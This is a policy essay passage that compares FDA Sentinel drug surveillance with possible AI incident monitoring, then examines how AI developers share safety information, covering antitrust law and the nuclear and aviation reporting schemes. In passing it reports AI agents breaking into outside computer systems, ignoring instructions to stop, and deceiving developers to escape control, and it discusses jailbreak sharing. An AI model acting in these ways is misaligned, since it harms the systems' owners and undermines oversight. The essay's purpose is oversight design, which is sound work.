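A query can go to only part of the network. *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants*, a study of blood thinners, used data from four national insurers and one state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. As of April 2024, the whole network held records under 371 million patient identifiers. About 129 million people were enrolled at the time, so the network was still receiving new data on them.

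### What Sentinel has found

The FDA can use Sentinel to estimate how many people a risk suspected from a voluntary report may affect. One query began with a published case of an infant who developed dangerously low blood sugar while taking nadolol, a beta blocker, for a benign growth of blood vessels. Doctors give children several beta blockers for uses the FDA has not approved, so the agency did not know how many children were at risk. It used Sentinel to find out how many children took these drugs, for what conditions, and how often they developed low blood sugar. After also considering side-effect reports, published cases and data from poison centres, the FDA approved new warnings on the labels of the whole class.

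Sentinel can also provide evidence against a suspected harm. A register of pregnancies had found more heart defects among infants exposed to the wakefulness drugs modafinil and armodafinil than among infants in a general register in Atlanta. But the numbers were small, and the mothers may have differed in other ways. Two Sentinel analyses found no link between the drugs and heart defects, and a later one found no link with other malformations.

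Sentinel studies often lead the FDA to conclude that it does not need to act. It reached that conclusion in 17 of the 86 studies Sentinel worked on from 2022 to 2024, while Sentinel data contributed to four label changes and one product withdrawal. Minutes of the agency's talks with drug companies, titled *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), list 784 completed analyses and 12 label changes since 2016. Comparing those two numbers understates how often safety studies lead to label changes, because one study can need several analyses and many of the analyses only count how often doctors prescribe a drug.

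Sentinel can also search for harms nobody has named in advance, by scanning a wide range of diagnoses for any that are unusually common after people start a drug. The FDA had done this for eight products by December 2025. The search on semaglutide flagged nausea, a known side effect, and obesity, a reason for taking the drug. The search on erenumab, a migraine drug, flagged headaches. The FDA investigated alerts from two searches further and closed both cases without a full evaluation.

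### Why Sentinel often cannot answer the question

Before the FDA can order a company to study a serious risk after approval, it must decide that side-effect reports and Sentinel will not be enough. From 2016 to 2021 it judged Sentinel insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns (60 percent), according to slides by the Sentinel System (2024). In *Six Years of FDA's Postmarket Active Risk Identification and Analysis System (ARIA)*, Maro, Nguyen and colleagues report that the FDA used Sentinel to evaluate 133 concerns in those years and had closed 54 of the evaluations.

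The FDA found Sentinel insufficient for another 134 concerns between 2022 and 2024. All but nine arose before approval, when the agency was deciding which studies to require from the company. The Sentinel Operations Center gives these reasons why Sentinel was insufficient, leaving out concerns about pregnancy outcomes and allowing more than one reason per concern.

| Reason | Safety concerns affected |
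|---|---|
| Records lacked structured clinical data, such as laboratory results | 60 |
| Billing codes could not identify the condition well enough | 43 |
| Nobody had validated a way to find the condition from the codes | 25 |
| The information was in doctors' notes or other free text | 25 |
| Patients' records did not cover a long enough period | 25 |
| The study needed another data source that Sentinel could not link | 21 |
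| Sentinel could not see medicines bought without a prescription | 9 |
| Too few patients | 3 |

More patients would therefore have solved very few of these problems. What Sentinel mostly lacked was detail about each patient.

The FDA is trying to add that detail and also plans to replace the distributed network. In November 2025 it told industry negotiators that a new design, Sentinel 3.0, would put all the data on one central platform, which agency staff would query directly instead of relying on contractors. In December the companies asked for more access to Sentinel's data and more explanation of when the FDA considers the data sufficient.

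On 14 August 2026, the FDA published a draft agreement with industry that it says would advance the new design and add technical meetings twice a year. The agreement would cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032, but Congress must first pass a new law, because the current fee programme expires in September 2027 (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026)).

### One query for every AI developer

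An AI version could start with the danger that the incidents of 2026 revealed. The regulator might ask how often agents enter computer systems without authorisation in ordinary use. Every developer would run the same program on its own logs of agents' actions and report the number of tasks, the hours agents worked and the number of confirmed unauthorised entries, broken down by model, month and type of work. The conversations and commands would stay with the developer.

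AI logs can be more detailed than Sentinel's records. A full log shows every command an agent ran, whereas an insurer can see that a doctor billed for a liver problem but often can't see the laboratory result. But an AI log usually ends when the user closes the session, while an insurer can see what happened to the patient months later.

Developers would need software to search their logs for events such as unauthorised entries, and when those events are rare, most of the software's alerts can be false. Suppose agents make ten unauthorised entries per million tasks, and the software catches nine of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless tasks, or about 1,000 per million. Fewer than 1 percent of its alerts are then real. If a second developer's software wrongly flags only one in 2,000 harmless tasks, that developer will report about half as many events even if its agents are just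 as dangerous.

The FDA sets high standards for identifying cases in Sentinel. One method uses billing codes to find patients with a rare brain infection, and about 90 percent of the patients it flags have the disease. For a safety question about multiple sclerosis patients, the FDA still wanted either a check of medical records or a method developed in those patients. AI developers would need to use the same version of the same search software, and trained reviewers would need to check the alerts. With about 1,000 alerts per million tasks, reviewers could check a random sample and estimate how many are real.

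A count of events means little without a denominator, a measure of how much the agents were used, and different denominators can lead to opposite conclusions.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Average length of a task | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Confirmed events | 20 | 10 |
| Events per million tasks | 20 | 100 |
| Events per million hours | 120 | 20 |

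B's agents look five times as dangerous per task but one-sixth as dangerous per hour. Hours, like the patient-years in Mosholder's antidepressant analysis, are the fairer measure if the danger accumulates as an agent works, and tasks are fairer if the danger comes mostly from how an agent begins. The regulator should collect data on both hours and tasks.

When the FDA used Sentinel to study a bowel complication of the drug alosetron, its comparison group was women taking eluxadoline, which has no known link with that complication. An AI regulator could compare a new model with the one it replaced. But customers may give the new model harder jobs, which would make it look worse. Developers can avoid this more easily than insurers can, by randomly assigning similar tasks to the old or new model for a few weeks.

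Pooling would make such comparisons much faster. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether agents cause more unauthorised entries when they work without pausing for human approval, and that the true rates are 20 per million tasks without pauses and 10 with them. The regulator would need to observe about 73 unauthorised entries to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That would take nearly 5 million tasks, split equally between the two ways of working. A developer whose customers run 800,000 such tasks a month would need about six months, by which time it might have replaced the model. Six developers of that size could pool enough data in about one month.

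### Harm outside the log

A log may record that an agent copied a file, but not that the theft later ruined a business. Sentinel has a similar problem with deaths, because insurers often do not learn why a member died. It linked some of its records to the National Death Index, a federal register, which increased the number with a cause of death from 4.2 million to nearly 82.4 million.

After a break-in, a regulator could get the time of the attack and the internet addresses involved from the victim and send them to every developer. Each developer would check whether its agents had made that connection and answer yes or no, without having to name a user. Such a query might have helped OpenAI trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own test sooner.

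Linking a chatbot conversation to a suicide attempt would be much harder. The regulator would have to match an account to a person's medical records, and some accounts have little identifying information beyond an email address. A study could recruit people who agree to the link, but people in crisis may be less likely to volunteer.

### Privacy and models the developer cannot see

If AI companies returned only counts, the regulator would not see users' private conversations, but software would still have to search them. The blood-thinner study did not need patients' consent, because it was public health surveillance and used records without identifying details. An AI regulator would need a similar legal basis. Conversations are also harder to anonymize than billing codes, since people may mention their employer, illness or family.

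Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no logs. The search software would then have to work while the agent is running and save only a tally. That protects the customer, but reviewers could not check later whether an alert was real. A central store like the one planned for Sentinel 3.0 would make follow-up questions easier to answer, but it would be as attractive to thieves as a central file of test records.

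Developers also see only part of how people use their models. Many businesses build products on a developer's model through an API, a connection between one company's software and another's. The developer receives the requests but may not know what the product does with the answers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that these products may lack safeguards that the developer's own app has, and that almost nobody has published research on how well businesses replace those safeguards.

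When people download a model and run it themselves, the developer may have no log of how they use it. Drug monitoring has a similar gap for medicines bought without a prescription, which the Sentinel Operations Center thinks its current system is unlikely to close. Cloud companies could count some of the use on computers they rent out, but not use on private hardware. The gap matters more for AI than for painkillers, because someone planning a crime has a reason to choose a model that nobody monitors. A falling rate of misuse in developers' logs might only mean that the worst users had switched to unmonitored models.

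### What already exists

Some developers already analyze usage without staff reading individual conversations. Anthropic's tool Clio uses a model to summarize conversations and group similar ones, then shows staff only groups large enough to hide individuals. Clio resembles Sentinel's open-ended searches because it can find uses that nobody thought to ask about. Strauss and colleagues criticized it for covering only users of Anthropic's own app, not businesses that used the API. Anthropic published a separate analysis of API use later in 2025.

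OpenAI came closer to answering a Sentinel-style question in October 2025, when it estimated that 0.15 percent of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This is a rate with a defined event and a denominator, but OpenAI chose the definition and did the counting, so the figure can be compared with a rival's only if the rival used the same method. It also has no comparison group. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot for help, so the rate cannot show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers their risk.

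Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect cases mainly from news reports. They can help reveal new kinds of harm and don't depend on developers' cooperation. But publicity skews them, as it does voluntary reports about drugs, because a famous company's failures attract more journalists. Strauss and colleagues call these databases piecemeal.

Governments have begun to require reports too. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's law allows 72 hours for a report. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that kill or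 injure people or cause a catastrophe, although it includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. An agent that broke into a company's computers without hurting anyone could easily fall outside the definition.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its code of practice sets deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

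These duties resemble a drug company's duty to pass on reports of side effects. The office that receives the reports still cannot calculate how often incidents occur, partly because it doesn't know how much the agents are used. Governments could get that information cheaply by requiring each developer to report, every quarter, how many tasks its agents performed and for how many hours.

### Who holds the records?

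Insurers record prescriptions and diagnoses to pay bills. They have little reason to make a particular drug look safe, and the drug's manufacturer cannot edit their records. An AI developer, by contrast, decides what to log and how long to keep it, and would run the regulator's query itself. Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies best placed to understand the risks of AI in use have financial and reputational reasons to play them down. Even an honest developer would have an incentive to log less, because it would then find fewer events.

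A regulator could test a developer's counts by planting events. Without telling the developer, it might open 50 ordinary accounts and have an agent from each break into a decoy computer that the regulator owns. If the developer's count included only 30 of the 50 break-ins, the regulator would have reason to think that the developer was missing about 40 percent of real events as well. The test works only if the developer cannot recognise the decoys.

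A better remedy would be to use records that developers do not control. Many businesses use agents from several developers and keep their own logs of what the agents do. Strauss and colleagues note that common monitoring tools increasingly make it feasible to give researchers access to such logs in a standard format. A bank that gives similar work to three developers' agents is much like an insurer whose members take three rival drugs. A network of such customers would be the closest AI equivalent of Sentinel. The network would miss people who use chatbots at home, and businesses might refuse to join if their logs could be used against them in court. Strauss and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that open their data to researchers.

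The regulator could then send the same query to both groups. If a sample of business customers found 30 unauthorised entries per million hours, and the developer reported only 10 for the same customers and months, the regulator would know to inspect the developer.

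## Can AI developers pool safety information without a regulator?

A regulator can compare developers' logs only if it has the power to ask for them. Developers could instead share information with each other, and six have had an agreement to do so since March 2025. They have shared jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. But no developer is known to be required to share the findings that would hurt it most. Older schemes suggest that firms share such findings more reliably when a regulator or an insurer gives them a reason to.

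### What developers share now

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the 2025 agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting training data
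- threats to models, such as details of people trying to steal or manipulate them
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

The agreement also lets recipients use the information to test their own systems, improve safeguards or prepare for incidents, but not for purposes unrelated to safety and security. A developer that learns of an attack on a rival's model may therefore try the same attack on its own model, which a narrowly worded government testing agreement could forbid.

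The Frontier Model Forum reported in a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop test data and guidance on questions that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements in safety but has given no figures. Felstead (2025) noted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details of how the exchange works were public. Outsiders cannot tell whether all six members contribute or one supplies most of the material.

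The Forum's membership also limits how widely information is shared. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing information with developers who are not members.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. Both relaxed some filters outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their results.

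OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse.

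The comparisons between companies were rough. In one test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had found by attacking particular OpenAI models. Claude may have scored well partly because nobody had looked for its weak points. A fair test would have given the attackers equal time with every model.

The exercise was more useful for sharing test methods than for sharing confidential information. All the models were already on sale, and OpenAI tested Claude through the same kind of API that customers use. Neither company learned from these tests what the other had found in its own unreleased models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's results mostly matched its own research priorities, though some scenarios, such as tests of whistleblowing, were unfamiliar.

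### Two discoveries in cryptography

In a more sensitive case, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and did not say whether they had shared their findings with each other.

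Comparing two such lists can reveal something that neither list contains. Suppose developer A has found 12 weaknesses, developer B has found 10, and six appear on both lists. B has found half of A's weaknesses, which suggests that it finds about half of all those that exist. The total would then be about:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the developers have found 16 weaknesses, so about four remain. If only two weaknesses appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 60, with 40 still to find. Neither developer could make this calculation alone. The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. If both searches tend to find the same easy ones, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

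The companies have not published any such numbers. Anyone with both lists could do this calculation, but the US government may be the only party that has them.

Developers have been slower to report their own failures jointly. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that the testing company Irregular told OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in late July that their models had broken into outside systems during its tests. All four belong to the Forum, but they disclosed the problem separately over seven weeks.

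### Why a developer may hold back

Suppose two developers each discover one jailbreak a month that also works on the other's model. Learning of a jailbreak raises a developer's payoff by 5, because it saves research, and revealing one lowers its payoff by 2, mostly because its rival benefits. If both share, each gains 3 a month, but a developer that learns its rival's jailbreak and keeps its own secret gains 5.

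The threat of exclusion can keep both developers honest. If a developer caught withholding one jailbreak is excluded from sharing for the next ten months, it loses 30. Withholding gains it only 2, so sharing is the better choice as long as the chance of being caught is above 2/30, or about 7 percent.

Suppose a developer discovers that its agents have attacked a hospital, and telling its rival would expose the developer to losses of 50. The developer does better to stay silent, even if it is certain to be caught and excluded from the exchange. A voluntary exchange can therefore work well for routine jailbreaks and fail for the worst incidents.

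Sharing safety information can hurt a developer in three ways. Rivals may gain, because an account of a failure can reveal how the developer trains its models or what its next one can do. Plaintiffs may obtain what was shared, since American courts let them demand relevant documents before a trial. An email warning a rival that "our agents ignore instructions to stop" would be strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger. And if the press reports the failure, the developer that looked hardest for problems may appear to have the most dangerous models.

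### What older schemes did about these fears

Nuclear plants began pooling safety information because of a missed warning. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and part of its core melted. An engineer at the manufacturer had urged the company to warn other plants, but it did not. The regulator also knew about the Davis-Besse incident.

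The nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect each plant about every two years and give it a confidential rating. Chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. Operators had less to fear from helping one another than AI developers do, because most of them sold electricity in separate territories. They also had a shared interest in safety, because one more accident could have turned the public against them all.

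Even so, INPO sometimes needed the regulator. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board much harder, and senior managers left.

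In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not know about the incident.

In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, arranged for the space agency NASA to collect voluntary reports of mistakes. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though crimes and accidents are excluded. In a newer programme, a non-profit company, MITRE, holds flight recorder data and staff reports from many airlines. Each airline can compare itself with the combined results but cannot see another airline's records.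 The FAA has agreed not to use the pooled data to punish anyone.

The aviation schemes therefore reward honest reporting, whereas INPO mainly makes poor performance expensive. Both depend partly on a regulator's power. A promise not to punish pilots who report their mistakes is valuable only because the FAA could otherwise punish them.

Industry centres for sharing information about cyber threats have an easier task than AI developers would. Since the late 1990s, banks, power companies and other industries have used them to exchange warnings, such as the internet address an attack came from. A bank that reports an attacker's address tells its rivals little about its own business, and it may be able to report anonymously. A 2015 law also protects companies that share such information from some lawsuits and from antitrust claims. Their weakness is that members can usually read everyone else's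 warnings without contributing any.

### Responsible Care

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's main trade association required its members to adopt a code of conduct called Responsible Care. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalty for members that ignored the code.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members. They found no evidence that the programme had sped up members' improvement, and members were improving more slowly than other chemical companies. King and Lenox suggested that firms could join for the reputation and then do little, because nobody would expel them.

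This study gives good reason to doubt that a shared promise will change what firms do if nobody checks. But it measured pollution, so members may still have learned from one another about preventing accidents, and Responsible Care was not mainly an exchange of confidential data. King and Lenox could run their test only because a federal law required factories to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined the program. No comparable public record exists for the Frontier Model Forum, so a researcher could not repeat the test on AI developers.

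| Scheme | What limits rivals' gains | What protects a firm that contributes | What a firm risks by holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Most plants served separate territories | Confidential ratings | A poor rating, higher premiums and pressure from other chief executives |
| Aviation programmes | Airlines see combined results, not one another's records | Names removed and penalties usually waived | Losing that protection if the FAA finds out another way |
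| Cyber threat centres | The information is mostly about attackers | Anonymous reports and legal protection | Very little |
| Responsible Care in its early years | Members did not have to share secrets | Little needed | Very little |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members may use the information only for safety and security | Confidential exchange | No publicly known penalty |

### What a regulator would change

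A regulator can help most with developers' fear that sharing safety information will benefit their rivals. If every developer must report, none is at a disadvantage for being the only one to disclose. The regulator can also warn one developer without showing it another's file, as the FDA does with drug companies.

Having a regulator does much less to protect developers from lawsuits. Plaintiffs can still demand a developer's own copy of any report it sends to the regulator. GlaxoSmithKline had given the FDA its paroxetine trials, but New York's attorney general still sued the company for fraud. Most federal appeals courts also hold that once a company shows a regulator its lawyers' confidential advice, it can no longer keep that advice from plaintiffs. Congress could shield the reports from plaintiffs, but if it shielded the underlying facts too, injured people might be unable to prove their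 case.

A regulator has mixed effects on developers' reputations. When everyone must report, an incident on file is less embarrassing. But a regulator may publish a warning that names the product, as the FDA does, or fine the developer. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange obliges them to report to regulators. The aviation schemes address this by separating the people who learn from mistakes from those who punish them.

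### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

A narrow exchange of safety information can usually pass this test. Developer A may tell B that a certain jailbreak works and how to block it, because this makes both products better. The exchange is more likely to fail if A adds that it will delay its next model until June to fix the problem, since B could then safely delay its own. A third party can reduce this risk by passing on the jailbreak without the launch date. If A and B each report to a government body instead, they need no agreement with each other.

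An agreement to slow development is much harder to defend, even if the motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

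### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging developers to cooperate on slowing AI progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They asked to represent subscribers nationwide.

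Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own or ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to what they call substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability".

The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving that there was an agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that they built the complaint from public statements. A company can praise a rival's idea without promising to act on it, although courts can infer a secret agreement from what companies say and do. The complaint is about the pace of development, not about exchanging jailbreaks, but it could still make lawyers more cautious about any meeting between the same companies.

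### A waiver or guidance?

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. He wrote that the government need not join the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts in November about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to avoid harm.

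Officials were also sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

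Companies can already ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission whether a planned exchange is lawful, but Just Security argues that the answer often takes months, which is too slow in an emergency. In 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. However, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

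Just Security argues that antitrust fears have prevented a coordinated response to foreign distillation campaigns, its main example of the harm done by uncertainty. In distillation, someone copies a model cheaply by training another on its answers. Antitrust fears have not stopped all cooperation. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that cites Bloomberg, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways to detect distillation.

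A bill that two senators and two representatives introduced in July 2026 would offer partial protection. Companies could share information about risks such as theft, distillation and the use of American models as weapons, according to *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before taking any coordinated action, and price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal. A company that was sued would have to prove it acted in good faith and only for security. The attorney general could still seek a court order to stop the conduct, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation.

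The bill would help most with sharing information about threats from outsiders, which developers already have good reason to do. It might not cover incidents in which an agent harms someone without an adversary being involved. Clear guidance that developers may exchange reports of such incidents, with prices, costs and launch dates removed, would do more to encourage pooling than a broad exemption. But if a collective slowdown is necessary, Congress should order it, because the companies could profit from weaker competition.

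### Government as host

Government can also host a voluntary exchange. For example, Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by early July 2026. The clearinghouse is supposed to verify reported software flaws and decide which should be fixed first.

Suppose three developers' models each report 1,000 possible flaws in software that hospitals use. Many reports will be duplicates or false alarms, and a small software company could spend months sorting them. If the clearinghouse finds that the reports describe only 400 separate, real flaws, and that 20 of these would let an attacker shut down equipment, the company can start with those 20. The clearinghouse can also ask the developers to search different programs next time.

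Developers have little reason to withhold this information, because the flaws are in other people's software, and reporting them may even make a model look impressive. But the clearinghouse would not collect reports of models that cheat, deceive their users or escape from tests. It also has a conflict of interest, because the Treasury must consult the NSA, among other agencies, and the NSA exploits software flaws to spy on foreign governments. The order has no rule for flaws that the NSA would rather leave unfixed.

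A bill by Senator Mark Warner comes closer to the aviation model. It would create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents and a framework for testing models before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Developers would need to trust the system's host not to punish them. Pilots could trust NASA partly because it does not license them. NIST similarly has no power over the release of a model, but developers might trust it less if its testing staff moved to the White House.

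A host without regulatory power would depend on what developers chose to report. Pilots report their mistakes because the FAA might otherwise find out and punish them. An AI developer has no similar reason to report an incident if no law requires disclosure and nobody else is likely to find out. Congress could give developers a reason by requiring them to report serious incidents and reducing the penalty if they report promptly.
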